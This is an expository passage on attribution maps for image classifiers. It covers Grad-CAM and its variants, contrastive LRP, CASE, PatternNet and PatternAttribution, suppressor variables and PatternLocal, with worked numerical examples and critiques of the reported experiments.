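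Mahendran and Vedaldi found that the plain gradient, like the modified rules, depended only very weakly on the class. Nie and colleagues computed maps for a photograph of a tabby cat with VGG-16, starting from the highest class score and from several others picked at random. The DeconvNet and guided backpropagation maps stayed almost the same, but the plain gradient map changed greatly. Nie and colleagues cite Mahendran and Vedaldi in support, although the two groups agree only on DeconvNet and guided backpropagation. They used different networks, and both compared the maps by eye, which is hard to do with grainy maps.

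### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, avoided the problem by stopping the backward pass early. Grad-CAM goes back only as far as the last convolutional layer, whose feature maps still record where in the image something appeared. Let $A^k$ be the $k$-th feature map of this layer, $Z$ the number of positions in it and $y^c$ the score of class $c$. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over all positions to get one weight per feature map, adds up the weighted maps and removes the negative values:

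$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The feature maps $A^k$ are the same for every class, and only the weights $\alpha_k^c$ depend on the class. The weights come from the true gradient, with no ReLU applied to the backward signal. Suppose there are two feature maps over two positions, $A^1=(3,0)$, which responds to a cat on the left, and $A^2=(0,2)$, which responds to a dog on the right. If the weights for "cat" are $(1,-1)$, the weighted sum is $(3,-2)$, and the final ReLU turns it into the map $(3,0)$. If the weights for "dog" are $(-0.5,1)$, the sum is $(-1.5,2)$ and the map is $(0,2)$. The final ReLU removes regions that count against the class, and without it the maps sometimes spread beyond the object of that class.

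The best-known example in the Grad-CAM paper is a photograph of a boxer dog and a tiger cat. The guided backpropagation maps for the two classes are almost identical, and each shows both animals. Grad-CAM marks only the cat for "tiger cat" and only the dog for "boxer". On the ImageNet localisation task with VGG-16, Grad-CAM's boxes for the top-ranked class were wrong in 56.5% of cases, compared with 61.1% for boxes from the plain gradient.

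The drawback of Grad-CAM is its low resolution. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 14 by 14 positions, spaced 16 pixels apart in the photograph. Such a map can show that the network used the region containing the cat, but not which details it used there. Selvaraju and colleagues therefore enlarged the Grad-CAM map to the size of the image and multiplied it, pixel by pixel, by the guided backpropagation map. They called the product Guided Grad-CAM.

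### Which factor carries the class

For a strip of four pixels with a cat on the left two and a dog on the right two, guided backpropagation returns much the same map for both classes, while the enlarged Grad-CAM map changes with the class.

| Map | For "cat" | For "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | (4, 0, 0, 3) | (4, 0, 0, 3) |
| Grad-CAM, enlarged | (1, 1, 0.2, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.2, 1, 1) |
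| Product | (4, 0, 0, 0.6) | (0.8, 0, 0, 3) |

The product looks both detailed and class-specific, but all of the difference between its two columns comes from Grad-CAM. Guided backpropagation determines which pixels within each animal are bright, and these are the same for every class. Selvaraju and colleagues wrote that Guided Grad-CAM highlights the cat's stripes, which are important for predicting "tiger cat". The product can't support this claim, because the stripes would appear just as clearly for any other class whose Grad-CAM map covers the cat, whether or not they matter to that class. Adebayo and colleagues later found that Guided Grad-CAM changes little when the weights of a network's upper layers are randomized, which fits this explanation.

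Selvaraju and colleagues also tested whether people could tell the class from the maps. They took photographs with exactly two labelled categories from the PASCAL VOC 2007 image collection and made maps for each category. They then asked 43 online workers which of the two categories each map depicted, collecting nine answers per map for 90 pairs of image and category.

| Map | Correct answers |
|---|---|
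| Guided backpropagation | 44.44% |
| DeconvNet | 53.33% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 61.23% |
| DeconvNet multiplied by Grad-CAM | 61.23% |

Guessing between two categories would be right about half of the time, so the workers learned nothing about the class from guided backpropagation and little, if anything, from DeconvNet. With 90 pairs, the gap between the two methods may be due to chance. Multiplying either method's map by Grad-CAM helped, but the workers still chose the wrong category almost 40% of the time. The study did not test Grad-CAM on its own, so it doesn't show whether adding the more detailed maps helped or hurt.

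Another experiment in the Grad-CAM paper covered patches of 2,510 images and computed the rank correlation between the resulting score changes and each map. The correlation was 0.168 for guided backpropagation, 0.254 for Grad-CAM alone and 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM. Combining Grad-CAM with guided backpropagation thus raised the correlation by 0.007, and all three correlations are low.

People may still trust the detailed maps. Selvaraju and colleagues showed 54 workers maps from VGG-16 and the less accurate AlexNet, in cases where both had made the same correct prediction, and asked which network seemed more reliable. On a scale from −2 to 2, where positive values favour VGG-16, the average answer was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation. So guided backpropagation maps helped people pick the better network without showing which class it had chosen.

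### Subtracting a map for the other classes

LRP had come first in the 2015 ranking, but a version of it that counts only positive weights turned out to have the same weakness as guided backpropagation. Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, used a rule that divides each unit's relevance $R_j$ among its inputs in proportion to input times weight, with all negative weights left out:

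$$R_i=\sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'} w_{i'j}^+}\,R_j$$

They applied it in every layer but the first of AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. For each photograph they made four maps, one for each of the three highest-scoring classes and one for ten classes picked at random from the top hundred. The four maps were almost identical.

Gu and colleagues blamed the forward masks and pooling switches, which determine the units that can receive relevance and are the same for every class. This can't be the whole explanation, because the plain gradient uses the same masks and switches, yet in the toy network with two inputs it gave $(1,-3)$ for one class and $(0,2)$ for the other. The masks determine where a signal can go, but its size and sign can still differ between classes. A fuller explanation, from 2020, is based on repeated multiplication by matrices without negative entries.

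Their repair, contrastive LRP, makes a second map for the opposite of the class and subtracts it:

$$R_{\mathrm{CLRP}}=\max(0,\;R-R_{\mathrm{dual}})$$

Gu and colleagues built the opposite of "zebra" in two ways. One version shares the zebra score equally among all the other classes and propagates it back. The other keeps the zebra unit but flips the sign of its last-layer weights. Because the rule counts only positive weights, the flipped version starts from the units whose weights for "zebra" were originally negative. LRP conserves the total, so either opposite map adds up to the zebra score, as the original map does, and Gu and colleagues could subtract it from the original without rescaling.

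In photographs containing both zebras and elephants, LRP highlighted both animals whichever of the two classes it was explaining. Contrastive LRP highlighted only the zebras for "zebra" and only the elephants for "African elephant". Gu and colleagues reported that, over many images, the contrastive maps always differed between classes but did not always make sense for the class being explained.

For each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, they also found the brightest point of the map for the correct class, covered a 9 by 9 patch there with average pixel values and recorded how much that class's activation fell.

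| Method | AlexNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random position | 0.077 | 0.081 |
| Plain gradient | 0.172 | 0.376 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.184 | 0.448 |
| LRP | 0.162 | 0.371 |
| Contrastive LRP, other classes | 0.209 | 0.384 |
| Contrastive LRP, flipped weights | 0.203 | 0.391 |

The subtraction improved on LRP in both networks, though only slightly in VGG-16, where guided backpropagation did best. Gu and colleagues presented the fall in activation as a measure of how well a map discriminates between classes. But guided backpropagation's maps ignore the class, so its top result in VGG-16 implies that the fall in activation measures something else.

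### CASE and the activation-based maps

By 2025, Grad-CAM's own family was under the same suspicion. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, tested Grad-CAM and four descendants that weight the feature maps differently. For each image they made one map for the network's first choice and one for its second choice, took the brightest 5% of pixels in each and computed the share that the two sets had in common. They drew 1,000 validation images for each network, kept those that the network classified correctly, and used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether the median overlap was below 50%. A small p-value means that the method passes. The p-values for ImageNet were:

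| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.87 | < 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.018 | < 0.0001 | 1 | < 0.0001 |
| Ablation-CAM | 1 | < 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| LayerCAM | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| Score-CAM | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | 1 |
| CASE | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |

Grad-CAM passed only on DenseNet, and that result depended on which layer was tested. Williamson and colleagues first used DenseNet's final convolutional layer, where fewer than 20 channels are active for a typical class. When they switched to the normalization layer just after it, where nearly all channels are active, only Score-CAM and CASE still passed.

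The test is easy to pass, since two random sets of 5% of the pixels would share about 5% of their members, but failing it doesn't always mean that a method is faulty. Selvaraju and colleagues had compared a cat with a dog in a photograph of both. Williamson and colleagues used collections with one label per photograph, where the class with the second-highest score is often similar to the first and the evidence for both lies on the same object. In the example with two feature maps, a "lynx" class with the weights $(0.8,-0.6)$ would get the map $(2.4,0)$, which after scaling is the same as the cat's because the evidence is in the same place, even though the network weights the features differently.

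CASE corrects the gradient before computing the map. For a class $u$, it takes the three classes that the network most often confuses with $u$ and averages the gradients of their scores with respect to the feature maps. Call the gradient for $u$ itself $g$ and this average $m$. CASE removes from $g$ whatever points in the direction of $m$:

$$g_{\text{kept}} = g-\frac{g\cdot m}{m\cdot m}\,m$$

A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. CASE multiplies the remainder by the feature maps, adds up the result and removes negative values, as Grad-CAM does. CASE was the only method that passed on all four networks.

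Williamson and colleagues also covered the brightest 5% of pixels in each map and measured how far the network's confidence in its prediction fell. On ResNet the average fall was 0.141 for CASE and 0.136 for Grad-CAM, a difference that could be due to chance. On ConvNeXt, CASE did significantly better than Ablation-CAM and LayerCAM. On VGG it did significantly worse than LayerCAM and Score-CAM, with a fall of 0.132 against their 0.154 and 0.147. The paper states that Grad-CAM++ also beat CASE on VGG, but its table lists a smaller fall for Grad-CAM++, 0.102.

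### Evidence or an enforced difference

Subtracting the plain gradients of two class scores gives exactly the gradient of the difference between the scores, $\nabla S_A-\nabla S_B=\nabla(S_A-S_B)$. In the five-unit network it is $(-2,0)$, so raising $x_1$ lowers class A's score relative to class B's, and changing $x_2$ makes no difference. Subtracting the guided backpropagation maps gives $(1,1)-(2,2)=(-1,-1)$, which assigns $x_2$ as much importance as $x_1$, because subtraction can't restore information that the backward rule has discarded.

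Contrastive LRP has a different weakness. It can make a small difference look large. Suppose the LRP map over three regions is $(50,30,20)$ for "zebra" and $(48,31,21)$ for its opposite, so both add up to 100. The difference is $(2,-1,-1)$, which becomes $(1,0,0)$ after clipping and scaling. The displayed map then consists entirely of a region where the two maps differed by only two points. Any two different maps with equal totals will produce some positive region, so a clean-looking result doesn't show that the difference was large or that it mattered to the network.

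In CASE, the difference between class maps is partly built in. When two classes are each other's only contrast class and their gradients have cosine similarity $c$, the projection leaves remainders whose cosine similarity is exactly $-c$. Gradients with a similarity of 0.9 therefore leave remainders with a similarity of −0.9. After the final ReLU, the two maps will tend to mark different places, and the more alike the original gradients were, the further apart the maps move. This holds for random weights as well as trained ones. Averaging three contrast classes dilutes the effect, but Williamson and colleagues found that the overlap hardly depended on whether they used one, three, five or ten. A low overlap is therefore weak evidence that CASE has found what distinguishes the classes.

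The projection can also delete real evidence for the target class. If the target gradient is $(3,1)$ and the contrast gradient is $(1,0)$, the first feature favours the target, because the network weights it three times as heavily for that class. CASE removes this feature and keeps $(0,1)$, whereas the gradient of the score difference is $(2,1)$. Williamson and colleagues found no vanishing remainders in 4,774 maps, but they counted a remainder as vanishing only if it was shorter than a millionth of the original gradient's length, or a ten-thousandth in their loosest check. A remainder with 1% of the original length would therefore not have counted as vanishing.

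An occlusion test that compared the effect on several class scores would be better evidence, but neither paper reports one. Gu and colleagues ran a similar test on hidden units. They picked eight units in the first dense layer of VGG-16 that were active for a photograph of a toyshop. LRP gave almost the same map for all eight, while contrastive LRP highlighted different toys, such as a lion, a gorilla and a panda. They then covered the patch for each unit in turn and recorded the activations of all eight. Covering a unit's patch usually lowered that unit's activation the most, and they saw similar results with other units and patch sizes. In this test, at least, the subtraction located parts of the image that individual units depended on.

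## PatternNet and the difference between a filter and a signal (2014–2025)

DeconvNet, guided backpropagation and contrastive LRP all use the network's own weights in the backward pass, though they treat the signal differently. Kindermans and colleagues objected that a weight describes how a unit extracts information from its inputs, which is a poor guide to where the information lies. Their method, PatternNet, replaces the weights in the backward pass with directions learned from data. The idea came from brain research, where many people interpreted the weights of linear classifiers as maps of brain activity.

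### Large weights on empty channels

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, examined classifiers that use brain recordings to tell two experimental conditions apart, such as imagining a movement of the left or the right hand. Each recording has many channels, such as one per scalp electrode, and the classifier assigns a weight to each channel. Researchers commonly took a large weight to mean that the signal of interest was present in that channel. Haufe and colleagues warned that a surgeon who trusted a map of these weights might cut the wrong tissue. Their paper appeared in *NeuroImage* in 2014.

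Their main counterexample has two channels. Channel 1 averages 1.5 in one condition and −1.5 in the other, while channel 2 averages zero in both. The noise has a variance of 1.02 in channel 1 and 0.15 in channel 2, with a covariance of −0.30. Channel 2 carries no information about the condition, yet the best linear classifier gives it twice the weight of channel 1.

Channel 2 gets a large weight because it measures part of the noise in channel 1. The sum $x_1+2x_2$ has the same class averages as $x_1$ alone, but its noise variance is only $1.02+4(0.15)-4(0.30)=0.42$. The correlation with the correct label rises from 0.83 for channel 1 alone to 0.92 for the sum, so a classifier without the large weight would do worse.

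Haufe and colleagues call the weight vector $w$ a filter, because it extracts an output $\hat s=w^\top x$ from the data. To find out where this output shows up in the channels, one needs a model in the opposite direction, $x=a\hat s+\text{noise}$. Its coefficient vector $a$ is the activation pattern, or pattern for short. They proved that if the noise is uncorrelated with the output, there is exactly one such pattern:

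$$a=\frac{\mathrm{cov}[x,\hat s]}{\mathrm{var}(\hat s)}=\frac{\Sigma_x w}{\mathrm{var}(\hat s)}$$

Here $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of the channels. In the example, channel 1 has a variance of 3.27, because the difference between the conditions adds 2.25 to the noise variance. Multiplying out gives $(3.27-0.60,\;-0.30+0.30)=(2.67,0)$, and dividing by the output's variance of 2.67 leaves the pattern $(1,0)$, which correctly shows no signal in channel 2. Under this formula, a filter points the same way as its pattern, and can stand in for it, if the channels are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Brain recordings and photographs don't meet these conditions.

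To measure how misleading filters can be, Haufe and colleagues simulated 100 data sets with 64 channels arranged in an 8 by 8 grid. The recordings were 10% signal, 60% structured distractor and 30% noise. The filters of a logistic regression had a correlation of only 0.44 with the true pattern. Two standard penalties, favouring small weights and few nonzero weights, raised this to 0.76 and 0.65. All the filters put large weights on a corner of the grid that contained only the distractor. The patterns computed from the same filters had correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 with the true pattern.

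A similar contrast appeared in a real recording. A single electrical source in a model of the head could reproduce each of five patterns with a correlation of at least 0.96. The corresponding filters reached at most 0.56, because filters do not describe activity that a source in the brain could produce.

Brain researchers still use this conversion. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it with MNE-Python, a software toolbox for brain recordings, and keeps only the size of each entry because the sign can depend on arbitrary factors such as how the classes are labelled.

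### A two-input example

Kindermans and colleagues extended the argument to neural networks with an even simpler example. The task is to recover a number $y$ from two inputs, $x_1=y+\varepsilon$ and $x_2=\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is random and unrelated to $y$. The weights $w=(1,-1)$ recover $y$ exactly, since $x_1-x_2=y$. The input splits into a signal $(y,0)$, which carries the output, and a distractor $(\varepsilon,\varepsilon)$, which the weights cancel.

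With $y=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, the input is $(1.5,0.5)$, the signal is $(1,0)$ and the distractor is $(0.5,0.5)$. The existing methods give the following answers:

| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient, DeconvNet and guided backpropagation | (1, −1) |
| Gradient times input | (1.5, −0.5) |
| Signal estimate that assumes the filter's direction | (0.5, −0.5) |
| True signal | (1, 0) |

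The gradient correctly describes the function, but it marks the second input as strongly as the first. Gradient times input, the result of the basic LRP rule for a linear model, adds up to the correct output of 1. It also includes the distractor's contributions of 0.5 and −0.5, which cancel in the forward pass but remain in the map. Kindermans and colleagues attribute the noisy look of maps made with that rule to these contributions. The estimate along the filter assigns half of the signal to an input that has none.

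The distractor largely determines the direction of the filter. If it entered the inputs as $(\varepsilon,0.5\varepsilon)$, the weights would have to be $(1,-2)$, although the signal would be unchanged. Different signals can also require the same weights. For the inputs $x_1=2y+\varepsilon$ and $x_2=y+\varepsilon$, the correct weights are again $(1,-1)$, but the signal is now $(2y,y)$. A method that uses only the weights therefore cannot recover the signal.

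This argument holds only if the distractor has some structure. If the distractor is just noise that is independent and equally strong in every direction, no weights can cancel it, and the smallest weight vector that extracts the output points along the signal. DeconvNet and guided backpropagation would then use nearly the right directions. Kindermans and colleagues therefore had to test which case applies to a trained network.

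### A criterion for signal estimates

A signal estimate $\hat s$ should account for the whole output, so $w^\top\hat s=y$, and the rest of the input should contribute nothing. These two conditions don't settle the matter. For the input $(1.5,0.5)$, the estimates $(1,0)$, $(0.5,-0.5)$ and $(0,-1)$ all satisfy them. Kindermans and colleagues added a test of what remains after subtracting the estimate $S(x)$ from the input:

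$$\rho(S)=1-\max_v\ \mathrm{corr}\big(w^\top x,\;v^\top(x-S(x))\big)$$

The vector $v$ is the best linear attempt to predict the unit's output from the remainder. If the remainder still predicts the output well, the estimate missed part of the signal and $\rho$ is low. A value of 1 means that a linear predictor finds nothing left. Suppose that $y$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability and $\varepsilon$ has a standard deviation of 0.5:

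| Signal estimate for the input (1.5, 0.5) | Remainder | $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|
| (0, −1), from an arbitrary direction | (1.5, 1.5) | 0.11 |
| (0.5, −0.5), along the filter | (1, 1) | 0.29 |
| (1, 0), along the pattern | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 |

The best direction follows from the criterion. If no linear predictor can find $y$ in the remainder, the remainder has zero covariance with $y$, so $\mathrm{cov}[x,y]=\mathrm{cov}[S(x),y]$. Assume that the signal is a fixed direction times the output, $S_a(x)=a\,w^\top x=a\,y$. The right-hand side becomes $a\,\mathrm{var}(y)$, and therefore

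$$a=\frac{\mathrm{cov}[x,y]}{\mathrm{var}(y)}$$

This is Haufe's formula for a single output. In the example, $\mathrm{cov}[y+\varepsilon,\,y]=\mathrm{var}(y)$ and $\mathrm{cov}[\varepsilon,y]=0$, so $a=(1,0)$ and the signal for the input $(1.5,0.5)$ is correctly estimated as $(1,0)$.

Kindermans and colleagues used the same framework to describe older methods. The estimator $S_x(x)=x$ treats the whole input as signal, as the basic LRP rule implicitly does. The estimator $S_w(x)=w\,y/(w^\top w)$ assumes that the signal lies along the filter, as DeconvNet and guided backpropagation do.

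The criterion can detect an estimator that leaves out part of the signal, but not one that returns the whole input, as $S_x$ does. $S_x$ leaves no remainder, so the covariance between the remainder and the output is trivially zero, even though the estimate includes the entire distractor. The criterion is therefore informative only for estimators that have to build the signal from a direction and the unit's output.

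### Why a ReLU needs two patterns

A single pattern works for a linear unit. But a ReLU outputs zero whenever $y=w^\top x$ is negative, so the weights only need to cancel the distractors that occur when $y$ is positive. The inputs that activate a unit may look quite different from those that don't, in which case a pattern averaged over both would not describe either group accurately.

For example, take a unit with weights $(1,-1)$ whose inputs are $(1+\varepsilon,\varepsilon)$ half the time and $(\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)$ the other half. In the first case $y=1$, so the unit is active, and the signal is in the first input. In the second case $y=-1$, so the unit is inactive, because the second input is larger. The covariance formula combines the two cases into the pattern $(0.5,-0.5)$, which is wrong for both.

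Kindermans and colleagues therefore proposed an estimator, $S_{a+-}$, with one pattern for positive $y$ and another for negative $y$. They matched the covariances separately in each regime and obtained

$$a_+=\frac{\mathbb{E}_+[xy]-\mathbb{E}_+[x]\,\mathbb{E}[y]}{w^\top\mathbb{E}_+[xy]-w^\top\mathbb{E}_+[x]\,\mathbb{E}[y]}$$

$\mathbb{E}_+$ is the average over the inputs with positive $y$, and $\mathbb{E}[y]$ is the average of $y$ over all inputs. The denominator scales the pattern so that $w^\top a_+=1$. In the example, $\mathbb{E}[y]=0$ and $\mathbb{E}_+[xy]=(1,0)$, so $a_+=(1,0)$. The same formula for the inactive inputs gives $a_-=(0,-1)$, and multiplying this by $y=-1$ gives the correct signal $(0,1)$. If the relation between input and output is linear, both patterns equal the single pattern.

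### The backward passes of PatternNet and PatternAttribution

PatternNet runs ordinary backpropagation with one change. Wherever the plain gradient multiplies by a unit's weights, PatternNet multiplies by the unit's pattern. With $A_l$ for the matrix that holds the patterns $a_+$ of layer $l$ in the places of the weights, the product from the first section becomes

$$A_1^\top D_1A_2^\top D_2\cdots A_{L-1}^\top D_{L-1}\,a_c$$

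PatternNet uses the same forward masks $D_l$ as before, so an inactive unit blocks the signal. It has no backward ReLU, so negative signals pass. PatternAttribution keeps this structure but replaces each weight with the product of weight and pattern, $w\odot a_+$. It estimates how much each input contributed to the output once the distractor is removed, and is meant to improve on LRP.

The data set with the inputs $2y+\varepsilon$ and $y+\varepsilon$ shows how the three methods differ at one unit. Its weights are $(1,-1)$ and its pattern is $(2,1)$. If a backward signal of 2 arrives, the methods pass down:

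| Method | Multiplies the signal by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | (1, −1) | (2, −2) |
| PatternNet | (2, 1) | (4, 2) |
| PatternAttribution | (2, −1) | (4, −2) |

The PatternAttribution values add up to the 2 that arrived, because $w^\top a_+=1$. Like LRP, the method shares out a fixed total.

Once the patterns are known, producing an explanation takes about as much computation as one backward pass. Learning them requires a sample of the network's input data, which DeconvNet and guided backpropagation don't need. PatternNet also treats every unit separately and adds up the results, so its explanation of a deep network is an approximation even if each pattern is exact.

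### The experiments on VGG-16

Kindermans and colleagues tested the estimators on a pretrained VGG-16. They computed the patterns from the first half of the ImageNet training images, which took three to four hours on four GPUs. Measuring $\rho$ took longer because it requires the best predictor $v$ for every weight vector in the network. They fitted these predictors on the second half of the training images, which took about 24 hours per estimator. They computed all results on the 50,000 validation images, which they had not used in either step.

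Random directions left almost all the information about the output in the remainder. The filter-based estimator $S_w$ did better in the first layer, where filters and patterns are apparently similar, but hardly better than random directions in the higher layers. This is strong evidence, at least for VGG-16, against the assumption behind DeconvNet and guided backpropagation that a unit's filter is the pattern it detects. The learned estimators, $S_a$ and $S_{a+-}$, did much better throughout. They were about equal in all but one of the convolutional layers, and $S_{a+-}$ was best in the dense layers.

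The other experiment was an occlusion test. Kindermans and colleagues divided each image into patches of 9 by 9 pixels, ranked the patches by total attribution, and replaced up to 100 of them, highest-ranked first, with their average colour. They measured how this changed the probability of the class the network had originally chosen. The probability fell fastest, by a large margin, for $S_{a+-}$ (PatternAttribution). $S_x$ came second, slightly ahead of $S_w$, and $S_a$ did poorly, beating only a random order.

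In one experiment, $S_a$ was far better than $S_w$ at capturing what individual units respond to, but in the other it ranked the patches worse. One possible reason is that it performed poorly in the dense layers, where a considerable correlation with the output remained. The backward pass crosses these layers first, so errors there affect everything below. A high $\rho$ for single units doesn't guarantee a good map for the whole network, and the success of PatternAttribution depends on more than replacing filters with patterns.

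Kindermans and colleagues also judged the pictures by eye. PatternNet's pictures are crisp, and the researchers noted with approval that the method recovers a signal close to the original image without extra ReLUs. This closeness is weak evidence, because the estimator $S_x$ returns the original image itself, which they dismissed as uninformative about how the network operates.

### Signal detected or class explained

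These experiments do not test class sensitivity. Every map and occlusion curve concerns the class the network had already chosen, and the criterion $\rho$ concerns single units. Zeiler and Fergus used DeconvNet to find which input pattern a unit detected, and PatternNet has the same purpose. It is better founded than DeconvNet because it is exact for a linear model, but it does not explain why the network scored "dog" above "cat".

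The formula gives some reason for doubt, because in PatternNet, as in the plain gradient, the class enters only through the last factor, here $a_c$. The repeated multiplication determines how much of the difference between two classes remains, and a 2020 analysis found that PatternNet's backward signal converges towards a single direction.

The software made the method easy to use but did not raise this question. Alber (2019), in *Software and application patterns for explanation methods*, shows results from PatternNet, PatternAttribution, guided backpropagation and LRP for the same photograph and VGG-16. The example code always starts from the unit with the largest activation in the final layer. Alber mentions that any other unit would work, but a user who runs the code unchanged will see a map for only one class per image.

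### Suppressor variables

Statisticians call the second input in the two-input example a suppressor variable. It is independent of the quantity to be predicted but improves the prediction when combined with another input. A watermark that appears mostly on photographs of one class is not a suppressor variable, because it is correlated with the class and a network can use it without another input.

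Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, calculated how explanation methods treat such an input (XAI stands for explainable artificial intelligence). In their model, $x_1$ is the class, 1 or −1, plus noise with standard deviation $s_1$. The input $x_2$ is pure noise with standard deviation $s_2$, and the two noises have the correlation $c$. The best classifier is linear, with the weights

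$$w_1=\alpha,\qquad w_2=-\alpha\,\frac{c\,s_1}{s_2},\qquad \alpha=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+(c\,s_1/s_2)^2}}$$

For noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the weights are about 0.70 and −0.71, so the suppressor gets about as much weight as the input that carries the class. With other values, the suppressor can get more than twice as much.

The gradient equals the weights, so it gives the suppressor a nonzero value. DeconvNet and guided backpropagation do the same, since they reduce to the gradient for a linear model. Wilming and colleagues showed that LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients also give the suppressor a nonzero value whenever the noises are correlated. LIME fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the input, SHAP averages the effect of an input over combinations of the other inputs, and integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path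 from a blank input. Haufe's pattern gives the suppressor exactly zero, as do a few other methods that use the statistics of the data. PatternNet and PatternAttribution inherit this result in the linear case.

The occlusion test also assigns importance to the suppressor. Wilming and colleagues analysed a simple version that sets one weight to zero and measures the rise in squared error. With the same variances and correlation, their formulas give a rise of 1.02 for $x_1$ and 0.25 for $x_2$. An occlusion test can thus give a map a higher score for marking an input that contains no information about the class. This makes the VGG-16 results harder to interpret, because Kindermans and colleagues used occlusion to evaluate a method designed to exclude such inputs.

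It is unclear how often this matters in practice. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) tested many methods on simulated data and found that LRP, among others, failed to reject suppressors. It also cautions that the effect of suppressors on real explanations is hard to estimate and may differ considerably between applications. Suppressors are plausible in photographs because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, but the simulations used linear data.

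### The case for the weights

One can object that the model uses the weights, so an explanation of the model should report them. Suppose the second input of the two-input example comes from a sensor that gets stuck at zero. The output then changes from $y$ to $y+\varepsilon$, or from 1 to 1.5 when $y=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$. An engineer who had seen only the pattern $(1,0)$ would not expect this change, but the gradient $(1,-1)$ shows that the output depends on the second input.

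A pattern can also mark an input that the model ignores. If both inputs are copies of $y$ and the model has the weights $(1,0)$, the covariance formula gives the pattern $(1,1)$. The second input contains the signal, but the model would give the same output without it. PatternAttribution avoids this mistake because it multiplies the weights by the pattern, which gives $(1,0)$. It still gives zero to the suppressor, so it would not help the engineer with the broken sensor.

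Haufe and colleagues strengthened the objection by showing that, for a linear model fitted by ordinary least squares, the pattern is proportional to the covariance between each channel and the target. Computing that covariance doesn't require training a model, so in this case the pattern describes the data, and examining the classifier adds nothing. The equivalence isn't exact for other training methods or for models with a penalty on the weights.

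The defenders of patterns reply that users draw conclusions about the world from these maps. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) points out that suppressors often won't match what an expert expects to be important, and that changing one can alter the model's output without affecting the real target. A doctor who acted on a map that highlights a suppressor might treat something unrelated to the disease. Wilming and colleagues therefore propose that an input should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the target.

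Both arguments are sound, but they concern different questions. Debugging a model or predicting how it will react to a fault requires the weights, while learning where in the data the information lies requires the patterns. Haufe and colleagues made the same distinction in 2013, between devices that only have to decode brain activity accurately and studies that have to locate it. Guided backpropagation and DeconvNet serve neither purpose, even in principle, because they miss the signal by using the weights and no longer describe the model's function after changing the backward pass.

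### PatternLocal

The proposal to require an association with the target can miss inputs that matter only in combination. Suppose the label depends on whether two numbers have the same sign. Neither number alone is associated with the label, so both would be unimportant under the definition, although together they determine the label. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that their definition applies to one input at a time and that nonlinear cases need further work.

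Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, take up this problem with a method called PatternLocal. They report that PatternNet and PatternAttribution had shown weaknesses on XAI-TRIS, a set of artificial images for testing explanations of nonlinear classifiers. Unlike PatternNet, PatternLocal ignores the layers of the network. It begins with a linear approximation of the model near one input, which LIME or the gradient can supply, and calls its weights $w$. It then takes training examples, gives those near the input more influence, and applies Haufe's formula to them:

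$$a=\frac{\mathrm{cov}[x,\tilde y]}{\mathrm{var}(\tilde y)+\lambda},\qquad \tilde y=w^\top x$$

The constant $\lambda$ stabilizes the estimate when few examples are nearby. Gjølbye and colleagues use the approximation's output $\tilde y$ instead of the true label, because a covariance with the label would explain the task and would not depend on the model. This partly answers the objection that patterns describe only the data.

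The test case has three inputs, $x_1=s_1+d$, $x_2=s_2-d$ and $x_3=d$, and the label is the sign of $s_1s_2$. The ideal classifier computes $(x_1-x_3)(x_2+x_3)$, so $x_3$ is a suppressor. With $s_1=1$, $s_2=2$ and $d=0.5$, the input is $(1.5,1.5,0.5)$ and the gradient of this product is $(2,1,-1)$, which has the same magnitude for $x_3$ as for $x_2$. If $d$ has variance $\sigma^2$, the covariance between $x_3$ and $\tilde y$ is $\sigma^2(2-1-1)=0$, and the full pattern is proportional to $(2,1,0)$.

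This calculation uses the covariances of the whole data set, although the method gives nearby examples more weight. If the neighbourhood is very small, the weighted examples spread about equally in every direction, their covariance matrix is close to a multiple of the identity, and the pattern is again proportional to $w$. The neighbourhood must therefore be small enough for a linear approximation to hold, but large enough to show how the suppressor and the signal vary together.

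Gjølbye and colleagues compared PatternLocal with guided backpropagation and several other methods on a held-out 5% of 40,000 XAI-TRIS images, each 64 by 64 pixels. The images show block shapes in noise, so the pixels a map should highlight are known. PatternLocal was clearly best when the label depended on the combined signs of two shapes. It also beat the other explanation methods when the shapes could move and rotate. But when the background noise was spatially smooth, which creates suppressors, two simple edge detectors matched or beat it on the moving shapes. Gjølbye and colleagues attribute this to the shapes' sharp outlines. They also tested brain scans with artificial lesions, which lack clear edges. There the edge detectors failed in the examples they show, and PatternLocal's maps lined up better with the lesions than LIME's.

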